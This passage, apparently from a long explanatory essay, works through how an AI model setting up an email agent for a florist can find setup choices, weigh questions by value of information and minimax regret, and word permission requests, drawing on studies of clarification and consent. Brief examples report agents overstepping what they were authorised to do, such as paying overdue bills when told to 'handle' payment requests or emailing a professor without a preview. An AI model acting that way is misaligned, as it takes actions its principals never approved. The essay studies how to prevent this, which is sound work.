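The next step is to negate one of these parts: "a reply that needs the florist's approval waits more than a working day". The assistant then looks for conditions that would bring this about. Let G be the goal, D everything known about the situation, and O a possible obstacle. With ⊨ meaning "logically implies", O counts as an obstacle if it meets two conditions:

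- {O, D} ⊨ ¬G: given what is known, O makes the goal fail.
- {O, D} ⊭ false: O doesn't contradict what is known.

"She is on a long flight without a connection" meets both conditions. "Her business partner rejects the reply" fails the second condition if she has no business partner, so the assistant can discard it.

The list of obstacles is also complete if {¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, D} ⊨ G, which means that the goal must be met if none of the listed obstacles occurs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give the example of an aircraft whose software allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning. The designers had assumed that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving along the runway. That assumption fails if the wheels are not out, if they are blocked, or if the plane is aquaplaning. This list of three obstacles is complete unless someone knows of another reason for the wheels not to turn. Similarly,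 the florist might have a signal and a charged phone and still not approve the reply, because she doesn't understand what the agent is asking. Trying to prove the list complete is a good way to notice a missing obstacle like this.

Finally, the assistant looks for responses to each obstacle. Van Lamsweerde and Letier name several strategies, and most apply to the flight example. The florist could prevent the obstacle with a standing rule that lets routine replies go out without her. She could have somebody else approve replies, or weaken the goal by promising a reply within three days. If she accepts that the obstacle will sometimes occur, the agent could soften the effect by telling the customer when to expect an answer. The florist's original request left each of these settings open.

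The method can go on indefinitely, so van Lamsweerde and Letier advise exhaustive analysis only for goals that concern safety or security. For other goals, the effort should depend on how likely an obstacle is and how much harm it would do. They also warn against choosing a response too early, because an obstacle may turn out to threaten several goals. For example, a lost internet connection could stop the florist from approving replies and from switching the agent off.

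### The florist's fourteen choices

Suppose the assistant proposes connecting the florist's Gmail account, calendar, price list folder and payment account. It can then look for setup choices by going through a checklist of the parts of access, autonomy and failure handling, reading what each connection would allow, and running an obstacle analysis. The table shows the choices each method finds, with one possible setting for each.

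| Setup choice | Found by | What pointed to it | A possible setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the agent send replies she hasn't read? | Checklist, tools | Permission to draft includes permission to send | Send routine replies, hold the rest |
| How much of her mail and files may it read? | Checklist, tools | The price list folder also holds supplier contracts | Put the price lists in their own folder |
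| When does its access end? | Checklist | "For how long?" | The day she reopens the shop |
| May it give a recipient's address to a courier? | Checklist | "Whose data?" | Only for confirmed orders |
| May it permanently delete mail? | Checklist | "Read, change or delete?" | No; request a narrower permission |
| May it issue refunds? | Checklist, tools | The payment account allows them | No; leave the account unconnected |
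| May it add or move deliveries? | Tools | The calendar connection allows changes | Read the calendar only |
| What does it quote when two price lists differ? | Obstacles | The reply may be wrong | Promise a firm price later |
| How long may a reply wait for her approval? | Obstacles | She is on a plane | Four hours, then tell the customer about the delay |
| Who decides urgent matters if she is unreachable? | Obstacles | A funeral is on Friday | A named colleague |
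| What do customers hear if the agent stops working? | Obstacles | The usage allowance runs out | An ordinary out-of-office message |
| Who notices and corrects a wrong reply? | Obstacles | Nobody is reading the sent mail | A colleague checks it each evening |
| What if an email asks for a new delivery address? | Obstacles | The sender may not be the customer | Hold the change until someone phones |
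| How can she stop the agent from her phone? | Obstacles | She may be far from her computer | Try the off switch before leaving |

The checklist finds six of the fourteen choices, reading the permissions adds one, and obstacle analysis adds seven. This split depends partly on how detailed the checklist is. A checklist that includes failure handling will already have the question "What should the agent do when it is unsure or blocked?", which covers several of the last seven rows. But the florist would struggle to answer such a general question, and it wouldn't remind her of her flight or the funeral.

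Reading the permissions adds only one row, but it also shows which limits the connection can enforce and which, like "drafts only", have to come from the agent's own settings. This method requires the least work from the florist, because the assistant can do it before she answers any questions.

Obstacle analysis finds only threats to goals that somebody has stated. An assistant focused only on email might write down the goal of answering customers promptly but not the goal that the florist can stop the agent at any time, which is where the last row came from. A vendor could reduce this risk by running the analysis once for email agents in general and adding the results to its checklist, much as OntoAgent learns from other websites. The assistant would then need to work out only what is particular to this florist, such as the flight.

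### Whether a complete list is too much

A nonexpert who is asked fourteen questions before she has packed might well give up and accept whatever the vendor has chosen. While developing LLMREI, Korn and colleagues noticed that several questions at once overwhelmed people, so they told the model to ask one at a time, or two if they were closely related. They didn't measure the effect. A long interview can also be tiring without being thorough. In ReqElicitGym, GPT-5.2 asked about 20 questions per website and still missed 87% of the details.

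A longer checklist can also make an interviewer less focused. When Jin and colleagues built OntoAgent's checklist from 15 example websites of each type instead of 5, the share of details it found rose from 69 to 73%. With 20 examples, useful questions came slightly later in the interview, and the efficiency score fell from 0.60 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The better coverage is worth this small loss of efficiency.

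The florist doesn't have to see every item the assistant considers. OntoAgent keeps its whole checklist in the background and asks about one item at a time, and the answers remove further items. The florist's assistant can rule out permanent deletion without asking her, by requesting a narrower permission. If she leaves the payment account unconnected, the agent cannot issue refunds through it. If she wants to approve every reply, a wrong price is less likely to reach a customer, but how long a reply may wait matters more. An assistant that hadn't listed both choices could easily miss that connection. The assistant still has to decide which remaining items to ask about and which to leave at a safe default.

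How the assistant shortens the list matters more than its original length. To keep their AI-written scripts short, Singhal and colleagues had interviewers rate how familiar each topic was and kept only the seven or eight most familiar. That made sense for interviews about everyday apps. For the florist, the same method would keep prices and delivery dates and discard the permissions she has never heard of.

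OntoAgent has a similar weakness. After the client rejects several suggestions under one heading, it asks whether she has any other requirements there and drops the heading if she says no. If it asked the florist whether she had any other requirements about failures, she might say no only because she couldn't think of any, much as Miyake and Norman's untrained students asked fewer questions about the technical manual. It would be safer to drop an item only when a specific answer makes it irrelevant.

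The objection is therefore a good reason not to give the florist the whole list, but the assistant should still make one. It is still unclear how many questions she would tolerate. Only six people tried OntoAgent in live interviews, and although they rated it more efficient than the other interviewers, all six were students with a background in software engineering.

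## Deciding which choices deserve a question

An answer from the florist is useful only if it could change what the agent does. If the agent can read her calendar but not edit it, asking whether it may move a delivery wastes her time. When an answer could change something, the agent has to weigh the trouble of asking against how much the expected result would improve if it learned the answer before acting. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information.

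### Acting, asking and holding back

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an email assistant for Microsoft Outlook that made this comparison. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want to schedule something. It then left her alone, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

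The choice depended on expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If p is the probability that she wants the action, the three options are worth:

- Acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- Asking: p × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(ask, unwanted)
- Holding back: p × u(hold back, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(hold back, unwanted)

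The system takes the option with the highest total. An unwanted action usually bothers a user more than a needless question, but if she wants the action, she would rather have it straight away than answer a question first. Holding back is therefore best when p is below a lower threshold, asking is best when p is between that threshold and a higher one, and acting is best when p is above the higher one.

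The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the system should need stronger evidence before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help is worse, so the system can act on weaker evidence. LookOut let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves, which would mean little to the florist. Another of Horvitz's principles could be more useful to her, that a system should do less but do it correctly when there is uncertainty. For example, LookOut showed the whole week when it couldn't work out the day of a meeting.

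LookOut's mistakes also did little harm, because a user who didn't want the appointment could close the window. The same rule applies to the florist's agent, but the losses are much larger because a customer who has received a wrong price will remember it.

### What the florist's answer is worth

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether the agent should send replies the florist hasn't read or only draft them. With illustrative figures for one week, sending saves her 60 minutes if she would approve of the arrangement, but adds 300 minutes of work if she wouldn't, because she has to placate customers and correct promises. Drafting saves her 20 minutes either way. The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that she would approve of sending.

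| Option | She would approve (80%) | She would not (20%) | Expected minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send without review | 60 | −300 | −12 |
| Draft only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 60 | 20 | 52 |

Although she would probably approve, sending without asking is the worst option. If the assistant can't ask, it should choose drafts. If it can, the expected saving rises from 20 to 52 minutes, so her answer is worth 32. In general, for actions a and unknown facts s:

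value of information = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

E is the expected value over s. The first term is the expected result if the agent learns s and then picks the best action. The second is the expected result if it must pick one action before learning s.

If the question takes her two minutes to read and answer, asking still leaves her 30 minutes better off. By Horvitz's thresholds, the assistant should then stick to drafts if it thinks her approval is less than 5% likely, allow sending if it thinks her approval is more than 99.4% likely, and otherwise ask. Two minutes is a low estimate because it leaves out the attention she loses when she gets many prompts.

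The calculation also assumes that her answer is right. She might misunderstand the question, or say yes without thinking because she is busy packing. If her answer is wrong with probability e and the agent follows it, the value falls to 32 − 96e minutes, which reaches zero at e = 1/3. If her answers are wrong more often than that, the agent would do better to stick to drafts whatever she says.

Most of the damage, 64 of the 96 minutes, comes from florists who say yes when they would really have objected, even though only one in five would object. The value of asking also falls to zero if florists never refuse by mistake but say yes half the time when they would have objected. Asking people who approve without reading is therefore worth much less than the first calculation suggests.

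Other choices don't justify a question. For example, the agent could move answered messages to a separate folder, which saves the florist five minutes if she likes it and wastes three if she doesn't. Leaving them in the inbox neither saves nor wastes time. If there is an 80% chance that she would like the folder, asking her would save 0.6 minutes on average, less than the two minutes she would need to answer. Even at 37.5%, where moving the messages is on average no better or worse than leaving them, asking would save only 1.9 minutes. The agent can therefore skip the question without estimating the probability, and just tell her where it put the messages.

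At the other extreme, suppose the agent could permanently delete old newsletters. The assistant is 99% sure that this would be fine and would save her ten minutes. But there is a 1% chance that she needs some of them, perhaps for suppliers' price offers, and would spend 600 minutes replacing what she lost. Deleting without asking would save her an expected 3.9 minutes. Asking first raises that to 9.9, a gain of six minutes from a question that takes two.

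The assistant might avoid even this question by finding a safer action. If moving the newsletters to the trash saves her nine minutes and restoring them would take her five, her answer is worth only about one minute. A reversible option can therefore make a question unnecessary, so the assistant has good reason to look for one before asking.

### Comparing one question with another

An assistant with several possible questions also needs to rank them. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, did this with the expected value of perfect information, which is the value of information when the answer is certain to be correct. In their example, someone asks an online forum for help with the Ubuntu operating system. Asking which version he has would help, but the make of his wifi card is irrelevant. Asking whether he runs one exact version on one exact type of processor is a poor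 question, because the helper would learn very little from a "no" or "I do not know".

Their formula averages over the answers the person might give:

value of question q = Σₐ P(a | request, q) × U(request + a)

P is the probability of answer a, and U is how useful the request would be with that answer added. Unlike the 32 minutes above, this sum doesn't subtract what the helper could achieve without asking. Subtracting it would lower every question's score equally, so the ranking would stay the same. But without that subtraction, the top question may still not be worth asking.

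Rao and Daumé trained neural networks to estimate both parts from 77,097 forum posts, each with a question and its answer. For a new post, the system took candidate questions from the ten most similar posts and ranked them. Its rankings matched experts' choices on 500 posts better than those of simpler models did. Two experts rarely agreed on the best question (an agreement score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the question one expert chose as best was nearly always acceptable to the other (0.87). An assistant that avoids useless questions may therefore do well enough without finding the ideal one.

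Their measure of usefulness is how complete the post becomes, which fits the florist's case less well. Specifying "Kind regards" or "Best wishes" would make her request more complete, but a wrong guess would do her no harm.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The assistant may have no good basis for the 80%, since it has never worked with this florist and there may be no records of what other florists wanted. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) proposes a rule that needs only a range for how much the user values each option. The regret of an option is how much better off the user would have been with the best alternative. Its maximum regret is the largest regret those ranges allow. The system recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, called the minimax-regret option.

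If the florist would have objected to sending, an agent that sends leaves her 320 minutes worse off than one that drafts. If she would have approved, an agent that drafts leaves her only 40 minutes worse off than one that sends. Drafting is the minimax-regret choice because its largest possible loss relative to the alternative is smaller, and choosing it doesn't require estimating how likely she is to object.

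This rule differs from always avoiding the worst outcome because regret also counts missed benefits. If unwanted sending lost her only 10 minutes, the maximum regret would be 30 for sending and 40 for drafting. The rule would then favour sending, while an assistant that considered only the worst outcome would still draft.

Boutilier and colleagues also use regret to choose questions. The system finds the minimax-regret option. If that option's maximum regret is above an acceptable level, the system asks a question, narrows the ranges to fit the answer, and recalculates. The table works through one such step with illustrative ranges and a third option for the florist. Before the question, the maximum regret of drafting is 40 because sending everything might be worth 60.

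| Option | Minutes saved | Maximum regret before the question | Maximum regret after her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft everything | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Send routine replies, hold the rest | 10 to 45 | 50 | 10 |
| Send everything | −300 to 60 | 345 | 345 |

One of their strategies is to consider only the current recommendation and the alternative that makes it most regrettable, and ask about whichever is less certain. Here, that is sending everything, whose estimated value has a range of 360 minutes and a midpoint of −120. The assistant therefore asks whether letting the agent send everything would leave her more than two hours worse off. If she says yes, sending everything is worth at most −120 minutes, and the recommendation changes to sending routine replies and holding the rest, with a maximum regret of 10. If she says no, drafting remains the recommendation, with a regret of 40, and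 the assistant needs to ask another question.

A different strategy always halves the widest range, whichever option it belongs to. With n unknown values and a total initial uncertainty of m, it is guaranteed to reduce maximum regret to ε within n log(m/ε) questions. In tests, however, it did much worse than the strategy that concentrates on the current recommendation, because it also asks about options that the user would never end up with.

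Minimax regret has well-known weaknesses. Adding an irrelevant option can change which of the others it recommends, and critics consider it too cautious. A Bayesian, who expresses uncertainty as probabilities, might say that the assistant should make its best guess at the 80% and proceed. Boutilier and colleagues reply that realistic probabilities for people's preferences are hard to construct, while ranges are easier to obtain. They also found that a few questions usually make the regret very low, after which the rule's caution hardly matters.

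Their method assumes that people can answer such questions consistently. The formal version of the question about the two hours would ask the florist to compare her option with a gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes, a comparison few people could make while packing a suitcase.

### Asking what the agent may change

Much of what the florist hasn't said concerns side effects, such as whether the agent may move a delivery while answering a customer. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an algorithm for asking the user which features of the world an agent may change. The agent knows it may change the free features and may not change the locked ones, and the rest are unknown. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise.

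In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. It doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move boxes or open certain doors. The table shows its routes, with step counts and a long detour added here for illustration.

| Route | What it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 4 |
| Past the first box | Box 1, door 2 | 6 |
| Past the second box | Box 2, door 2 | 7 |
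| Around the boxes | Door 2 | 9 |
| Long detour | Nothing | 15 |

The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It plans as if every unknown feature were free. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It locks the carpet and plans again. The best route now moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both are relevant.
3. It locks further combinations of relevant features until no new ones turn up. Locking the carpet and box 1 brings in box 2. A third box and a third door never appear on a best route, so the robot needn't ask about them.
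4. For each possible question, it finds the permissions that would make the robot most regret asking this instead of another question of the same size.
5. It asks the question with the smallest maximum regret and plans again with the answer.

Four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the algorithm can skip 11 of them because a route it has already found must still be the best.

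Suppose the robot may ask about only one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user would have allowed only door 2. The robot then takes the 15-step detour instead of the 9-step route it could have taken after asking about the door, so the regret is 6. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that she would have allowed only the carpet, and the regret is 15 − 4 = 11. The robot therefore asks about the carpet. If it may ask about two features, the best pair is the carpet and door 2, with a maximum regret of 3. Asking about box 1 alone never helps, because every useful route that moves it also opens door 2, but asking about both can help.

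The choice to ask about the carpet also shows a weakness of ignoring probabilities. Most people would object to a dirty carpet but not to an open door. If there is a 10% chance that the user would allow a dirty carpet and a 90% chance that they would allow an open door, asking about the carpet saves 1.1 steps on average, while asking about the door saves 5.4. An assistant with even a rough idea of what people usually allow should use it to choose its questions.

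Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested the algorithm in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. It always found the minimax-regret question, and was faster than checking every combination. A simpler method that builds up the question one step at a time was often as good for short questions but did worse as they grew longer. In a variation, the robot could close a door behind it, which made asking about the carpet more useful than asking about leaving the door open. Closing the door takes one extra step, so the robot can respect either preference, much as the agent can move newsletters to the trash instead of deleting them.

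The florist's agent may have no safe plan to fall back on. For that case, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, have the agent ask questions until it either finds an acceptable plan or knows that there is none. Suppose the agent could have Friday's funeral flowers delivered by a courier or by another florist, and either would need the recipient's address. In the paper's small example with the same structure, the user has a 50% chance of permitting the step that both plans need and a 60% chance of permitting each of the other steps. Asking about the step that both plans need first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both plans. Starting with the step that the user is most likely to allow takes 2.24. This version needs estimates of the probabilities.

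Both algorithms work from a list of features that someone has already written. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model of the task leaves out that effect. Such a robot can't ask about the rug. Likewise, neither algorithm can choose a question about a feature missing from its list, so the assistant still needs the checklist and the obstacle analysis.

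### Recent methods for agents

An agent can also discover partway through a task that it lacks something. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a small model called a clarifier, which looks at the result each time the agent uses a tool and decides whether to ask the user anything. It aims for the greatest expected information gain:

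I(G; A | Q, x) = E[H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A)]

G is the user's goal, x is what has happened so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula gives the expected drop in uncertainty about the goal. Calculating it exactly is impractical for open-ended goals, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward questions that led a model to assign a higher probability to the user's true goal. Saying nothing scored zero, and a question that only added confusion got a negative score.

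The researchers tested the clarifier on simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Across five agents, the success rate was 23.6% without a clarifier and 27.3% with it, at about 1.2 questions per task. With a larger model that lacked this training, there were 2.6 questions per task and the success rate was 23.0%, slightly lower than with no clarifier. When the researchers raised the maximum number of questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Extra questions can therefore hurt even when the user is a program that can't get tired, possibly because the added conversation distracts the agent.

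However, information gain differs from value. The table compares the two for the florist's earlier choices. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Choice | Chance that she would agree | Information in her answer | Value of her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send replies without review | 80% | 0.72 bits | 32 minutes |
| Move answered messages to a folder | 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.6 minutes |
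| Permanently delete old newsletters | 99% | 0.08 bits | 6 minutes |

An assistant that maximised information would be as likely to ask about the folder as about sending, and would ask about deletion last. Deng and colleagues reward information about the goal of a specific task, which makes trivial questions less likely, but their reward doesn't account for the harm a wrong guess would do. Their clarifier also asks only after a tool has run, which works for a failed search but is too late if the tool has sent an email.

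Agents also ask poor questions when they mix up different reasons for being unsure. An agent shopping for a shirt may hesitate because hundreds of shirts look alike or because the user never mentioned a size. More careful searching helps with the similar shirts, but only the user can supply the size. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent separately score its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request at each step. The uncertainty score runs from 0 for a complete request to 1 if critical details are missing, and the agent must ask the user when this score reaches 0.5.

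Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in a simulated shop and a simulated household, and compared this approach with two versions of a single confidence score. The separate number helped agents tell incomplete requests from complete ones in nine of ten combinations of model and setting, but the size of the benefit varied. In the shop, GLM-4.7 asked questions about 83% of the incomplete requests, up from 30% with the simpler single score. GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5%, up from 8.5% with the single score.

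However, averaged over all tasks, including standard ones with nothing removed, agents succeeded slightly less often with the two numbers (27.0%) than with the simpler single score (28.6%). Based on the failed runs, Matsnev suggests that agents spent too much effort debating whether the request was complete and too little on the task. The florist's assistant might avoid this by considering such questions during setup, before the agent has any work to do.

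A fixed threshold of 0.5 also doesn't account for stakes. If the florist's assistant is equally uncertain about both choices, it should ask about sending and skip the question about the folder.

### Bad estimates and rare disasters

Rough guesses like these are often good enough for calculating expected utility. In the example about sending, the assistant should ask at any probability between 5% and 99.4%, so estimates of 60% and 95% lead to the same decision. The 300-minute loss can also be a rough estimate. If unwanted sending wasted only 30 minutes, allowing it would become the best choice if the assistant couldn't ask, but her answer would still be worth ten minutes.

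Extreme confidence is more dangerous because it leads an assistant to skip questions. When Matsnev tested GPT-5.1, its stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate by 24 to 66 percentage points on average, depending on the tasks and the method. A model this overconfident can't establish that it is 99.4% sure of anything. Its figures may still be good enough to rank questions, since the agents often reported higher confidence in runs that succeeded. But an assistant should not skip a question about an action that could do serious damage just because its stated confidence is high.

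Rare disasters are harder to handle. Suppose tidying a folder saves ten minutes but might destroy family photographs, a loss the assistant counts as 30,000 minutes. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, asking first is worth three minutes, just enough to justify the interruption, but at 1 in 100,000 it is worth only 0.3 minutes, which isn't enough. No assistant can tell these two probabilities apart for a folder it has never seen.

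Under minimax regret, the agent must ask before tidying the folder, since tidying without asking might save ten minutes but could lead to a regret of 30,000. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a decision with good average results is little comfort to someone for whom it turned out badly. They mention purchasing clients who wanted a guaranteed limit on their losses even when large losses were unlikely.

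If the assistant counted every conceivable disaster, though, it would have to ask about everything, since any reply to a customer could in theory end in a lawsuit. Somebody has to decide which disasters are likely enough to matter, and the vendor can judge this better than the florist or her assistant. A loss that strikes one user in 10,000 will probably never happen to the florist, but a vendor with a million users will see about a hundred cases. It can use those cases to list the actions the assistant should always ask about, such as deleting files that have no backup.

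### Permission is not a prediction

All of these calculations treat the florist's approval as a fact to discover. If the assistant is 99.5% sure that she would let the agent send replies, her answer is worth only 1.6 minutes, so the rule is to go ahead without asking. But predicting that someone would agree is different from having her agreement. The computer science students objected when their agent emailed a professor without a preview, even though most of them thought the email was adequate or good.

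One response is to subtract a penalty from the utility of acting without permission, even when the user would have agreed. The assistant could then keep Horvitz's rule, but a large enough benefit would always justify acting without permission. The penalty also makes no sense when the decision belongs to someone else, as with Amazon's rule that a second person must approve changes to live systems.

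*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, a system that tests whether an action follows from evidence such as the user's request, the tool's documentation and what has happened so far. It checks whether the tool suits the task, whether the details come from that evidence, and whether the evidence supports only one reading of the request. In one example, a user asks an agent to "handle" payment requests, and the agent pays the overdue ones. The user might have wanted that, but could equally have wanted to reject them or just see a list, so the agent should show her the requests and ask.

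Across 11 models, ProvenanceGuard misjudged fewer unjustified actions than a language model simply asked to judge each action. The share misjudged fell from 44.3% to 2.1% on one set of tasks and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. On the second set, ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer of the runs that were going well (13.0% instead of 31.2%), so stricter rules about permission don't have to mean more interruptions.

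The two approaches fit together if the agent does only what it has permission to do until it gets an answer, and uses the value of information to decide which permissions to request. Zhang, Durfee and Singh already do this when they treat unknown features as locked. Under this rule, the florist's agent can only draft until she allows it to send. Asking gains 40 minutes if she says yes, so with an 80% chance of a yes it is worth 32 minutes, the same as before. At 99.5%, it is worth 39.8 minutes instead of 1.6. Asking for permission is therefore more valuable when the agent is confident of a yes, whereas confidence lowers the value of asking about a fact, because the agent can act on its guess.

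Asking permission for every small step would become tiresome. A request to answer customers' email reasonably covers looking up their orders, and filing answered messages is easy to undo. The stricter rule should apply to actions that are hard to reverse, spend money, reach other people or reveal their data, unless the florist's request clearly includes them.

### From fourteen choices to three questions

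By this standard, most of the florist's fourteen choices don't need a question. Narrow access or a cautious default settles many of them. Her calendar probably shows when the shop reopens, so the assistant can propose ending the agent's access on that date and let her correct it.

The agent still needs to ask her whether it may send routine replies she hasn't read, whether it may give the courier a recipient's address for a confirmed order, and who should deal with urgent messages when she can't be reached. Only she can answer these questions, and a wrong guess on any of them would affect other people. The colleague she names for urgent messages could also, if they agree, check the sent mail each evening and phone customers who ask for a new delivery address.

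No study has tested this selection of questions, and a different florist might need others. The order also matters, because one answer can change how useful the other questions are. The assistant should first ask whether the agent may send replies, because if the florist says no, it is worth asking how long a reply may wait.

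## Wording the question so a nonexpert can answer it

A question can describe a setting accurately and still leave the florist unable to answer it. The best-known evidence comes from Android phones. In 2011, anyone installing an app from Google's store saw a list of the permissions it requested, such as "Read phone state and identity", and could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users and interviewed another 25 while they used their own phones.

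Few people looked at the permissions list. In the survey, 17.5% said they had checked the permissions of the last app they downloaded. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess during an installation, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but skipped it, and ten didn't know it existed.

Most people also misunderstood the list. Survey respondents answered questions about three randomly chosen permissions and got 21% right on average. Only eight of 302 (3%) got all three right. An answer counted as correct only if the respondent ticked every correct meaning and no wrong one, but 53% of answers included at least one correct meaning.

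Interviewees struggled even with an app they knew. They read its permissions aloud, explained them, and then said whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge. Only nine of the 25 were right, no better than guessing, and three of the four whose app could send messages said it couldn't. If the florist's answers were this unreliable, the assistant would do better to keep to drafts without asking her.

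Some participants recognised every word without knowing what it meant for their phone. One understood the permissions only "in terms of the face value of the words". Simpler words led to other mistakes. Android grouped the permissions under large, plain headings and put the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money". About a third of people (35%) knew that this permission let an app make calls, and nearly as many (32%) thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card.

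People also couldn't tell what a permission left out, because that required knowing which other permissions existed. The florist would have the same trouble with "read your email". She couldn't tell from those words whether the agent can also delete it.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises OAuth, the standard behind many "Allow access" screens, because its permissions cover general operations while the user has a particular task in mind. A $500 spending limit doesn't mean that an agent told to pay $100 may pay $499. Likewise, the florist may understand "send email" perfectly and still not have said which emails the agent may send.

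Everyday words like "remember" can mislead her too. Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that an assistant's memory lasts only for one conversation. A florist who believes this might let the agent remember her customers' details because she expects it to forget them when the conversation ends.

### Five ways to ask about one choice

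The assistant has at least five ways to ask whether the agent may send replies that the florist hasn't read.

| Form | How it might read |
|---|---|
| Technical setting | "Allow this app to manage drafts and send email?" |
| Consequence | "May customers receive replies you haven't read? You can't take an email back." |
| Concrete case | "A customer demands a refund at midnight. Should the agent answer at once or leave you a draft?" |
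| Multiple choice | "Which replies may go out unread? None; only those about opening hours and deliveries (recommended); all" |
| Draft to correct | "The agent will answer questions about opening hours and deliveries. It will hold complaints for you. Change anything that's wrong." |

Felt and colleagues recommended that permissions describe risks instead of resources, for example by replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". They didn't test the new wording, but a recent experiment tested something similar for agents. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests. In one example, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor report.csv, but the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

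Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information. The last two groups saw the same facts, but the final group also saw a statement that combined those facts to say what the action would do.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
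| The action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals dropped further when the prompt stated the consequence, but that drop could be due to chance, since the plausible range for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People with the fullest information found the work more demanding, and they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half the requests they saw were unsafe.

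Stating the consequence is therefore promising, but the statement has to be true. In a separate test, the software that looked for forbidden consequences found 89.2% of 120 violations. A user who relies on the statement gets no warning about the violations it missed. For the florist's question, the assistant can avoid much of this risk by taking the consequences from the vendor's documentation. The software professionals in *Let the Agent Do It?* decided partly by an action's scope and risk, and the researchers recommend making it clearer whether the user can reverse the action. The florist needs this information too, because she may not realise that sending an email and deleting a draft differ in whether they can be reversed.

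### Cases she can judge

"Replies you haven't read" covers everything from a thank-you note to a dispute about a wedding, so the florist may find it easier to judge a particular case. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes. It invented cases for some people to judge and asked others yes-or-no or open questions. For comparison, another group wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new examples.

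The experiment involved 388 people and three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. In most comparisons, answering questions led to better predictions than writing a paragraph, and people generally found it no more demanding. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three topics, although the experiment had too few participants to confirm this for the bread topic.

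The email address topic is the closest to agent setup, because few people have thought about which characters an address may contain. On this topic, only the invented cases improved GPT-4's predictions by a statistically significant amount over having no information about the person. The written paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse, though perhaps by chance. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

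The .edu example suggests that cases can bring out the tacit knowledge that requirements engineers look for. The florist may not have a policy on complaints, but she knows what she'd want done with an angry message from the bride whose wedding is on Saturday. The evidence is limited, though, because GPT-4 is long out of date and a participant who misjudges an email address harms nobody.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later let users rehearse cases like these with an email agent that invites speakers to university seminars. Before the agent contacts anyone, the organiser can watch it correspond with simulated speakers, with a few weeks of email simulated in a few minutes. In the paper's worked example, a professor asks to speak by video, which no existing rule covers. The agent stops and asks the organiser, who types "Zoom is allowed". The system saves this answer as a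 rule for later requests.

Ten people tried the simulation on two consecutive days. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8, and their comfort with letting it send them as well rose from about 3 to 4.3. One participant said the simulation "forced me to think about how I would handle that". However, all ten used AI every day, and feeling comfortable with an agent doesn't mean its rules are right. Two organisers who went on to use the agent with real speakers still met situations the rehearsal hadn't covered.

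A user's answer about one case also doesn't show which other cases it covers. If the florist wants to see the midnight refund demand herself, she may want to see every refund demand, every complaint, or everything that arrives at night. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. After she answers, the assistant should therefore propose a rule, such as "hold every message that mentions a refund", and let her widen or narrow it.

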